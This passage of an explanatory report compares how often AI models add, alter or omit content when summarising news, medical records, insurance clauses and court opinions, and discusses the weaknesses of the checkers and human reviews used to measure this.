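- *Benign* meant a clear hallucination that a reader would accept because general knowledge or common sense supports it.
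- *Questionable* meant that people could reasonably disagree about whether it was a hallucination at all.

A summary took the worst label among its spans. The final collection had 660 summaries of 66 passages.

When the annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Even experienced readers often missed errors until someone else pointed them out. The annotators then discussed their disagreements, though Bao and colleagues encouraged them to keep their judgments if they were confident. After the discussion, agreement on whether a summary was consistent or unwanted reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.748, or 0.58 when "questionable" was included as a separate category.

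The checkers did little better than chance. Bao and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries a checker catches and the share of faithful ones it passes. Random guessing gets 50%. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, got 57.7%, the commercial HHEM-2.1 got 55.7% and its open version got 51.4%. In *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara advertises that its checker outperforms GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. On these summaries the commercial version did outperform both, and it beat GPT-4 by a couple of points.

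This result is partly due to how the summaries were selected. When five checkers disagree about a summary, at least one must be wrong, so selecting such summaries lowers those checkers' scores. But the MiniCheck family of checkers, which wasn't used in the selection, scored only 50% to 55%, so the summaries were also hard to check.

The labels give some evidence that capable models lose rank through harmless additions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, and joint seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too. In 21% of its summaries, the most serious hallucination was benign.

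Tamber and colleagues later compared checkers on FaithBench and on three collections of more ordinary summaries. They excluded the FaithBench cases labeled benign or questionable. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three checkers, each used on whole summaries and on separate claims. GPT-4o's results come from two prompts.

| Checker | Unit checked | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
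|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Summary | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Claim | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | Summary | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | Claim | 74.3% | 73.3% | 76.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | Summary | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | Claim | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 65.3% |

Splitting summaries into claims raised the scores of all three checkers on FaithBench but lowered scores in eight of the nine comparisons on the other collections. Some of the gain for HHEM and GPT-4o on FaithBench is an artefact, because Bao and colleagues had used both checkers on whole summaries to pick the hard cases. The open HHEM scored under 70% on RAGTruth with or without splitting, although its training data included part of that collection.

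These error rates are large compared with the differences on the leaderboard. A checker that wrongly flagged 5% of faithful summaries would give a perfect model a measured error rate of 5%, and one that missed half of the errors would halve the measured rates of models that do make errors. A larger collection of articles reduces the effect of chance but not these errors. Correcting for them requires a sample that people have labelled. Vectara now uses a commercial checker, which may be more accurate than the open one.

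### Guiding a judge with annotated examples

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve on these checkers with FaithJudge. It prompts a general-purpose model, usually OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high, with an article and several summaries of it in which people have already marked the errors. Each marked error comes with its label and the relevant part of the article. The model then classifies a new summary of the same article as consistent or inconsistent. The examples indicate which details other models tend to get wrong in this article and how strict the annotators were.

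To test the method, Tamber and colleagues hid the labels of one FaithBench summary at a time and showed the judge the other nine labeled summaries of the same article. These examples raised o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy to 84.0%, from 68.8% at best without them, and GPT-4o's from 65.9% to 79.5%. With the examples, o3-mini-high caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. More examples made it better at catching errors and only slightly more likely to raise false alarms.

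FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human ranking than Vectara's leaderboard was. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed the human order in six, and the leaderboard reversed it in 16.

The 84% excludes summaries whose worst label was benign or questionable. When Tamber and colleagues counted those summaries as errors in a separate comparison, the score was 77.6% with examples and 65.2% without. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 summaries labelled benign, but by the standard the benefit letter requires, each of those 50 would count as containing an addition.

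FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article it uses, which is practical for a fixed benchmark. The benefits office writes about a new record each time, so it would have to annotate several letters about each claimant before it could check a new one. Annotated letters about similar records might also help the judge, but Tamber and colleagues didn't test that.

The choice of judge also strongly affects the rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini-high and Llama 4 Maverick each judged the same set of responses, 511 from each model. Gemini judged 31 of its own responses unfaithful, while o3-mini-high counted 52 and Llama 71, so Gemini's rate ranged from 6% to 14% depending on the judge. The ranking changed much less. All three judges put Llama last, including Llama itself, and Gemini placed o3-mini-high narrowly ahead of itself, so these results show no obvious favouritism.

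Newer checkers appear to do better than HHEM but still miss many errors. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists results from March 2026 for five checkers. The strongest, RT4CHART, caught 71.8% of the unfaithful answers, and 84.5% of the answers it flagged were unfaithful. Vectara's checker raised no false alarms but caught only 26.9% of the unfaithful answers, which would make a model's rate of unfaithful answers look about a quarter of what it is. The list doesn't give the version of Vectara's checker, so this result can't be taken as the accuracy of the current leaderboard.

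### Turning data into prose

News articles are a poor substitute for a decision record, but RAGTruth also contains a closer match. In that task, a model receives labelled fields and values about a business from the review site Yelp and writes a prose overview. Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to score twelve models on 150 of these records and 150 articles from RAGTruth. The table gives the percentage of outputs that FaithJudge classified as unfaithful or invalid.

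| Model | Article summaries | Overviews from data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| o3-mini-high | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.7% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.7% | 22.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.3% | 23.3% |
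| Phi-4 | 8.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 51.3% |

Nine of the twelve models did worse with records made up of data fields than with articles. One likely reason is that a model can copy phrasing from an article, but a record contains almost no sentences, so the model has to supply every verb and connection itself. The model also has to interpret the fields. If a restaurant's record has no value for outdoor seating, for example, the model may write that the restaurant has no outdoor seating.

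Rates also vary much more between models on data (4.0% to 51.3%) than on articles (6.7% to 14.7%). An office that picked its model by a summarizing score could therefore choose badly. For example, Phi-4 and o3-mini-high have the same rate on articles, but Phi-4's rate on data is twice as high.

The judge's balanced accuracy on the data task was 85.1% with annotated examples and 75.1% without them. It probably missed unfaithful overviews more often than it wrongly flagged faithful ones. If it had wrongly flagged 15% of faithful overviews, it would have flagged about 22 of 150 even for a perfect model, but it flagged only six of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The true rates may therefore be somewhat higher than those in the table.

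These rates could be much lower for a benefit letter, though. Tamber and colleagues left out records on which none of six older models had hallucinated, so the remaining records are harder than average. An overview of a business also leaves room for description and praise, while the letter has to convey only six fields in a few plain sentences. The best of these models had a rate of 4% in 2025, and newer ones may do better. But at 4%, an office that sends 50,000 letters a year would send 2,000 with at least one unfaithful claim.

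### What a rate per summary leaves out

A summary with one harmless addition counts the same as one with five dangerous errors. R1's "South Korean" would make its summary fail, and so would turning a suspected cause of cancer into an established one. Two models with the same rate can therefore pose very different risks. Medical reviewers often count errors per sentence and grade their severity, which is more informative but takes far more work.

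Omissions mostly don't affect the score, because these checkers test only whether the source supports the output. The benefit letter that never mentions the review would pass. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a program that copied out parts of the article would technically avoid hallucinations. On Vectara's leaderboard, a model could lower its hallucination rate by writing one safe sentence about each article. The average summary length would reveal this if the summaries were extremely short, but it would not reveal that summaries of normal length had left out an important exception.

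Developers can also optimise their models against a fixed checker. According to DEV.co, Vectara keeps its articles private so that models can't overfit to them, but people have downloaded the open version of HHEM more than 3.5 million times. A developer could generate ten summaries of an article, keep the one with the best HHEM score and train the model on it. Some of the improvement would be real, but the rest would come from summaries whose errors HHEM misses. The commercial checker probably misses some of the same errors, so the published rate would fall faster than the number of errors.

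## Clinicians' reviews of medical summaries

A doctor who compares a model's summary with its source can notice what is missing and judge whether an error could hurt the patient, neither of which Vectara's score measures. Doctors have reviewed notes drafted from consultations, summaries of long records, and discharge documents in this way. Discharge documents explain what happened in hospital and what should happen next.

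In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors for what they believe to be the largest manual review of notes written by a language model. GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts of mock consultations in general practice. The researchers tried 18 configurations, which differed in the prompt or the sequence of steps, on 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

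Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of these were major. The table gives the types.

| Type | What the note did | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Gave information that was not in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | Denied a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixed up unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality | Suggested a cause without explicit support | 20 |

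Fabrications and invented causes add content, while negations alter it. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). Errors in the plan are serious because it often contains instructions to colleagues or the patient. Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about negations there, since a reader who wasn't at the consultation can't tell which of two conflicting statements is right.

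### From sentences to notes

A doctor signs a whole note, so the rate per sentence understates how often the doctor has something to correct. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, which gives 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note and one major hallucination in every five or six notes. If errors were independent, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

or about a third. The true share is probably lower, because a difficult consultation or a poor prompt can produce several errors in one note.

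The 1.47% is also an average over very different configurations, so it doesn't describe any one system that a hospital could buy. One configuration produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and without it the average falls to about 0.32 hallucinations per note. In another, clinicians wrote the 25 notes themselves, and the total of 450 notes appears to include them.

The doctors found that the notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. This rate is not directly comparable to the hallucination rate, which is roughly half as high, because the two have different denominators. Transcripts averaged about 110 sentences, many of which no doctor would write down. Notes averaged 3.8 omissions each, about nine times the number of hallucinations.

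Asgari and colleagues emphasise that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions, so a single hallucination was more likely to matter. But the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a patient's note was more likely to be missing something important than to contain something important that was made up.

### Telling the model not to add anything

Two of the prompts that Asgari and colleagues compared, in configurations 3 and 8, told the model, "DO NOT ADD any content that isn't specifically mentioned IN THE TRANSCRIPT." The configuration 3 prompt also told the model that every decision was "life or death", but both prompts still led to hallucinations.

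Configuration 8 had a more detailed structure. The model had to write a SOAP note, a standard format that separates what the patient reports, what the doctor finds, the assessment and the plan. It also had to mark a problem's status as unknown if the transcript didn't give it, and to record important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. The table compares four configurations, each with 25 notes.

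| Configuration | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: first structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: revised structure and style | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: extract facts, then write | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 11: fixed fields, revised prompt | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be due to chance. If the two prompts were equally good, five errors would split at least that unevenly about three times in eight. The fall in omissions is more convincing. But several instructions changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. Allowing "unknown" may plausibly have helped, because it gives the model something accurate to write where it might otherwise guess.

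In configuration 5, the model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from those. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29, increases far too large to attribute to chance. Asgari and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but the second step used the extracted facts instead of the transcript, so errors from the first step could carry over into the note, as they did in the experiments on repeated rewriting.

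In configuration 11 the model filled in fixed fields, and the major omissions disappeared. The fields alone can't explain this, because an earlier version with fields but a less developed prompt had 61 major omissions. The researchers also compared each new configuration with its baseline on the same 25 consultations, so the later prompts may suit those consultations better than new ones.

Telling models not to add information also failed to prevent additions in summaries of real patients' notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen emergency visits in San Francisco. The prompt asked for a discharge summary and told the models not to include any information that wasn't in the note. Two emergency doctors in training checked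 each summary and found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and 64% of GPT-3.5's. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5's had no errors of any kind.

In their comments, the doctors described 48 hallucinations by GPT-4. In 15, the model filled in words that the hospital had removed to protect the patient's identity, for example by supplying "headache" where the note had a gap. Another 11 mentioned specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, and seven added advice on when to return to the emergency department.

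The gaps were partly due to the study's design, since a hospital using the tool would give it the complete note. But decision records have gaps for other reasons, and the model filled the gaps it was given. This led to the error with the highest harm score, in which the summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the actual diagnosis was a migraine. The invented follow-up and advice resemble "your monthly income" in the benefit letter, since discharge summaries usually include them.

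Neither study shows how much the instruction not to add content helped. Both prompts that Asgari and colleagues compared contained it, and Williams and colleagues used only one prompt. Without it, GPT-4 might have added much more. Both studies do show that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 kept adding content despite a clear instruction not to. Newer models probably follow the instruction better, but a hospital or benefits office would have to measure by how much.

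### Doctors make errors too

In a study by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. The researchers also compared their best configurations with human-written notes from an earlier study, which averaged one error and four omissions. They concluded that careful engineering can bring a model's error rate below that of humans.

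That conclusion deserves somewhat less weight because it compares the best of many configurations with an average from another study, whose reviewers may have been stricter or more lenient. All the researchers also worked for Tortus AI, and their first prompts came from the company's own product. The consultations were simulated, and real ones have more interruptions, poor sound and relatives who answer for the patient.

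An independent comparison also found doctors' and a language model's summaries close in quality. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had seven doctors write 70 simulated patient records. A different doctor and GPT-4 each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three more doctors rated the summaries without being told who had written them. In their comments, the raters identified 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. They thought GPT-4 less likely to omit important information but much more likely to include superfluous material. Overall, they slightly preferred the doctors' summaries, rating them 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for GPT-4's.

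The raters correctly identified the writer about 90% of the time, so any prejudice for or against AI could have affected their scores. The same seven doctors also did the writing, summarising and rating, though none rated their own work.

Matching doctors may be good enough for a hospital, where a busy doctor would otherwise write the note, but it is a weak standard for the benefits office, which could send a standard letter with the six fields filled in.

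### Notes and summaries from hospital systems

Many clinics now use scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, tried one and produced 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the doctors' ratings of 356 of these notes, all from their own clinics. The doctors reported omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the scribe had recorded something from the conversation incorrectly, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

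Most of the errors were mild, but 5.3% of the notes contained one that the doctor rated as a serious risk if left uncorrected. One note told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. A less serious error is more like the changes that matter in a decision letter. The doctor had set a condition for continuing a medicine, and the note simplified this to "take for one month".

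The doctors had no transcript, so they checked the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. They would probably notice an invented diagnosis but could more easily miss a dropped "possibly". They used a broad standard for omissions, counting anything missing that they would have put in the note themselves. The doctors were volunteers, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had asked for.

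Doctors were supposed to correct the drafts before approving them. They left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged, so some drafts entered the medical record exactly as the model wrote them. Taylor and colleagues couldn't tell whether those notes contained errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often doctors missed mistakes.

Missing information was also the more common complaint when ten doctors at the University of California, San Diego, tested a tool that summarises earlier notes. The tool used GPT-4 and was part of the hospital's records system, made by the company Epic. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analyses the doctors' comments on 147 summaries and counts 46 remarks about missing information and five about hallucinations or other errors. These aren't error rates, because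 the doctors commented on whatever struck them.

Another 27 remarks concerned technical limits. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, so when the notes exceeded that limit, some never reached the model. No instruction to the model could have prevented those omissions. A benefits office would have the same problem if its software passed only part of the record to the model.

One of the five errors changed the severity of a disease. A cardiology note described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe, but the summary called it moderate, according to the doctor's comment. Kahl and colleagues write in their discussion that the summary substituted "severe" for "moderate", which most readers would take to mean the opposite change. Doctors use the severity grade when they choose a treatment, and either word reads equally well in a summary.

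Doctors reported far fewer hallucinations than other errors in summaries from a later tool. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in 2025, in which 11 doctors received a draft summary for each of their patients every morning. According to Epocrates, the tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft each summary, refine it and check it for hallucinations, and linked every statement to the note it came from. Doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries, less than 8% of the 1,274 that TechTarget reports. They reported hallucinations in 2% of those 100, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%.

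The built-in check may be why hallucinations were rare, although the pilot didn't test a version without it. Checking each statement against its source wouldn't detect a missing statement. In the most serious case, the summary correctly reported that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral antibiotics to prevent an unrelated problem. A reader could easily have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. One doctor rated the omission as likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk.

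### Discharge instructions in other languages

A doctor can check a faulty summary against the chart, but a patient usually has nothing to compare translated instructions with. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, professional translators scored AI and human translations without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of 34 sets of instructions that contained at least one error with a possible clinical impact.

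| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Vietnamese | 82.4% | 38.2% |
| Simplified Chinese | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Somali | 97.1% | 32.4% |

The difference for Spanish is small enough to be chance, but the differences for the other three languages are not. The rates are considerably lower when counted by section instead of by whole set, meaning everything a patient takes home. In Chinese, 52% of the AI's sections and 20% of the professionals' had such an error. The professionals' rate nearly triples when counted by whole set.

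Other work supports the better result for Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet translated 100 sets of instructions, and Spanish-speaking doctors and interpreters judged the translations accurate. Mohamed and colleagues also found that facts were preserved much better in some languages than in others, so an office that tests its letters in Spanish learns very little about its letters in Somali.

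### Why reported rates run from about 1% to over 60%

In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) report that hallucination rates in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. They credit this range to Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues' review of 30 studies, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*. But 1.47% is the per-sentence rate that Asgari and colleagues published in 2025, after the review's search ended in June 2024. An upper figure that is easier to trace is the 64% of GPT-3.5's emergency summaries that contained hallucinations.

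Much of this range comes from counting in different units. GPT-4's 100 emergency summaries contained 48 hallucinations, or 0.48 per summary, and Asgari and colleagues' notes had 0.42 each. The rates of 42% and 1.47% therefore describe nearly the same frequency of error. The match is partly a coincidence, because the emergency study counted contradictions of the source separately and included the 15 filled-in redactions.

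Some studies count errors in smaller units, such as single data points. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that recorded simulated medication histories from video got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or about 2%. The errors included a tablet strength of 145 mg recorded as 160 mg and an allergy to prawns recorded as no known allergy. At that rate, and with independent errors, about 12% of letters with six fields would have at least one field wrong. The benefit letter should have fewer errors, since its writer only has to copy the fields rather than extract them from a video.

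Reported hallucination rates also depend on how hallucination is defined. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) scored the same 100 consultation notes under two rules. When they told a judge model to flag everything that the consultation didn't state explicitly, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When they allowed synonyms and reasonable medical inferences, and gave the judge medical reference material, it was 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and benefits from the lower figure, but many of their objections to the literal rule are sound. For example, writing "metformin" hardly adds content when the patient said "Glucophage", a brand name for the same drug.

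Their lenient rule also accepts a likely peptic ulcer as supported when the patient mentions only burning stomach pain and antacids. A doctor might want this diagnosis in a draft, but it is an addition under the strict requirement for the benefit letter, because the model supplied it and nobody had made it. An approved glossary would cover the brand name but not the ulcer, so the rate for a rephrasing step is between 9.1% and 35.2%.

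Reviewers' access to patient records matters just as much. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of Dutch discharge summaries, each with one by a doctor and one by GPT-4o. The eight reviewers reported no hallucinations, but they didn't have the full patient records, so they could catch an invention only if it was implausible or conflicted with the doctor's version. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the model's summary in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's in 95.5%, which suggests that they had concerns about some of the model's summaries despite reporting no hallucinations.

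An automated check against the full record at another hospital gave a very different result. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) estimated that summaries from Stanford's ChatEHR tool contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. This kind of check may instead overcount errors, because the program may flag a correct statement when it fails to find the supporting passage.

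Reported omission rates depend even more on how hard reviewers look. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that searches a patient's record for facts a summary should have included. Two clinicians reviewed its ten strongest suggestions for each of 25 model-written summaries of hospital stays. Both agreed that at least one suggestion was a clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. When a pipeline based on a language model chose the ten suggestions instead, they confirmed an omission in only 12 of the 25. The Stanford doctors, who reported omissions in 25% of their summaries, had no such list.

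Small samples widen the range further. Of the 18 studies in Bednarczyk and colleagues' review that reported the size of their human evaluation, ten used 50 documents or fewer. If the true rate is 40%, the rate measured in 50 summaries can be about 14 points higher or lower by chance.

Clinicians who check a medical summary against its source don't always mark the same sentences as hallucinated. *CARE* (2026) measured the overlap between two clinicians' labels and reports an F1 score between 0.44 and 0.80, depending on the collection. If each clinician had marked nine sentences, a score of 0.44 would mean that they agreed on four. When only one or two sentences in a hundred are hallucinated, that much disagreement can double or halve the reported rate.

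## Lawyers' reviews of legal summaries

Clinicians can call an error minor if it wouldn't change a patient's treatment. In a contract or a judgment, one changed word can alter what somebody owes or may claim, even when an ordinary reader would think both versions mean the same thing. The table gives invented examples of changes that matter to lawyers.

| Change | Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A duty becomes a choice | The office shall review the decision if the claimant asks | The office may review the decision if the claimant asks |
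| An exception disappears | Late requests are invalid, unless illness caused the delay | Late requests are invalid |
| An argument becomes a finding | The claimant argued that the payroll data were wrong | The court found that the payroll data were wrong |
| A remark becomes a holding | We need not decide whether notice by email is enough, though it may well be | The court held that notice by email is enough |
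| A date changes | Payment is due before 1 March | Payment is due by 1 March |

A holding is a court's ruling on a point that it had to decide, and lower courts generally have to follow it. A remark on any other point, which lawyers call obiter dictum, doesn't bind them. Someone who relied on the rewrite about email would cite the case for a rule that it never established. The missing exception counts as an omission under the definitions used for the benefit letter, but it also changes the remaining rule so that it applies to people who were ill.

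Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 changes of this kind to sentences from two Quebec statutes. The edits included replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), swapping the insurer and the insured, multiplying a sum by ten, and changing "before" to "after". On average, the edited sentences shared about 93% of their words with the originals, so measures of word overlap barely reflect the changes.

Synonyms are also risky. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, point out that Quebec law defines an automobile by mechanical power and a vehicle by mechanical or human power. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile, so swapping the two words in an insurance clause could change what it covers.

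### Insurance clauses in plain language

Beauchemin and colleagues also ran the legal review closest to the benefits office's task. They instructed an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo to rewrite clauses from Quebec's home and car insurance forms in simpler French without changing the meaning. Five law students compared 297 of the rewrites with the originals, spending at most five minutes on each.

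The students first placed each rewrite in one of three bands: accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1). They then started from the top of the band and took off a point for every hallucination, omission, factual mismatch or inconsistent use of a legal term. A 10 meant only that the legal meaning "tends to be preserved", because most of them were reluctant to call any two texts equivalent.

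In one original clause, an exclusion no longer applied "under the following conditions". GPT-4 Turbo changed this to "under certain conditions", so policyholders reading the rewrite can't tell what the conditions are or where to find them.

The overall result depends on which students' ratings one trusts. When Baral reanalysed the ratings, three students gave an average score of 7.61, in the accurate band, and the other two gave an average of 4.34, in the imprecise band. For 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Pairs of students gave the same score only 26% of the time. The students may have disagreed partly because neither they nor the model had the rest of the contract. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that some students used their knowledge of the field to infer the missing context.

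The students agreed enough to show that omission was the most common error. Baral found that the more a rewrite differed in length from its original, usually by being shorter, the lower its average rating, with a correlation of 0.64. People often simplify a clause to shorten it, so the task itself pushes the model towards omission.

The scores also don't show how serious an error is. A rewrite that turned one duty into a choice but was otherwise perfect would have received 9 out of 10 from a student who put it in the top band, even though a single change of that kind would be a failure in the benefit letter. A model that Baral told to use the same scale gave the deliberately edited statutes an average of 6.69.

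### Summaries of court opinions

The US Supreme Court publishes an official summary, called a syllabus, with its opinions. A lawyer employed by the Court writes it and the justices approve it, so it is an unusually good human standard for researchers to use. In *CaseSumm*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) had second- and third-year law students read opinions and compare five summaries of each. People wrote three of the summaries: the syllabus, one from the legal site Oyez and one from the commercial service Westlaw. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the fourth, and Mistral 7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained on 5,455 syllabuses, wrote the fifth.

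The students didn't know who had written which summary. They ranked the five for coverage, relevance, clarity and style, and counted the false facts in each. They did 57 readings in total, covering 33 cases.

The students found ten errors in Mistral's summaries and reported at least one error in roughly 20% of them. GPT-4 Turbo was about as accurate as the syllabuses and Oyez, and the students often ranked its summaries above the human-written ones, especially for clarity. But with only 57 readings, Mistral's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points between GPT-4 Turbo and the Court's own lawyers.

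Some of Mistral's errors were serious. In a death penalty case, a lower court had paused the execution while it considered the prisoner's arguments, then rejected them all. According to Mistral's summary, that court had ruled for the prisoner and found the Texas death penalty scheme unconstitutional. In another case, a man testified that the police had held him without outside contact until five or seven days after his arrest. The summary gave the number of days from when he signed a statement instead. The number was unchanged, so a check that only compared figures would miss the error.

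GPT-4 Turbo's errors were harder to spot. In a case about a state's flag law, the Court assumed for the sake of argument that the state had a valid interest in preserving the flag as a national symbol, but still ruled against the state. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the Court had rejected this interest, when the Court had deliberately left open whether it was valid.

Another listed error is debatable. GPT-4 Turbo described the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a body that oversees public company audits. Heddaya and colleagues count this as a misrepresentation because the opinion describes the board as having a much wider role in the accounting industry, including rules on hiring and professional ethics. Many lawyers would probably accept the short description as fair.

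Supreme Court opinions may also be unusually easy for a model to summarise. The cases for which Heddaya and colleagues list errors date from 1963 to 2010, and lawyers have written about many such cases for decades. GPT-4 Turbo's training data probably included some of that commentary, so the model could draw on it as well as on the opinion. It would have no such commentary to use when summarising a new decision by a benefits office.

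A study of European judgments fits this explanation. In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate 100 statements of law that models had drawn from decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The experts rated most of them highly, but the statements from well-established cases were better than those from recent ones. Later judgments may also have made the older rules clearer, so memory isn't the only possible reason for the difference.

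### Submissions to a parliamentary inquiry

The most widely reported comparison of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In January and February 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a financial regulator, tested Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the model summarised public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each summary scored the human-written summaries 81% and the model's 47%, according to interest.co.nz. The scores measure quality, so they don't mean that 53% of the model's summaries contained errors.

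One reviewer complained that a summary added analysis "which did not come from the document". Others found that the model missed emphasis and context or focused on side issues. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* adds that much of people's lead over the model came from finding references to ASIC in a long document, which the trial's report called a notoriously hard task for this type of model. Three of the five reviewers guessed that they were reading AI text, so the test was only partly blind. Amazon Web Services wrote the report, and the model's poor result is more believable because the company sells AI services.

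### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

Some court briefs cite non-existent cases, typically because a lawyer asked a model for supporting cases and it made some up. The model had no source to rephrase, so these errors don't show how faithfully it would rewrite a judgment it was given.

A model can damage a citation while rephrasing. One opinion that Heddaya and colleagues used cites *Sherbert v. Verner*, with its volume and page. Mistral's summary changed the name to "Sherbert v. Velelline" and gave the wrong volume and page. This is an altered citation to a real case, though it looks like an invented one, and comparing the summary with the opinion would reveal the change.

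A false description of a real case is harder to catch than a non-existent case. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* sorts citation errors into five kinds. A database lookup exposes two of them, non-existent cases and mismatched names, but the checker needs the text of the opinion to find the other three. A benefit letter that cited the right regulation but misstated the rule would also pass a lookup.

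Magesh, Surani and colleagues studied legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). According to The Decoder's *AI legal assistants are making mistakes in one out of six cases*, they counted two types of hallucination, answers that were wrong and answers that described the law correctly but cited a source that didn't support them. They considered the second type potentially more dangerous, because users may trust an answer that comes with a genuine source.

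Baral gives their overall error rate as 17% to 33% of queries. This isn't the rate of misdescribed sources, because it combines both types and includes failures to find the right document. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also advises caution because the study seems to have tested older versions of the products.

### Disagreement and missing facts

Reviews of legal summaries tend to use very few reviewers. Two experts rated the European statements of law. For *BriefMe* (2025), which includes summaries of arguments from legal briefs, one author with legal training reviewed 105 summaries. With a single reviewer, readers can't tell a model's errors from that person's own reading of the text. Such readings can differ widely, as they did among the five law students in Quebec.

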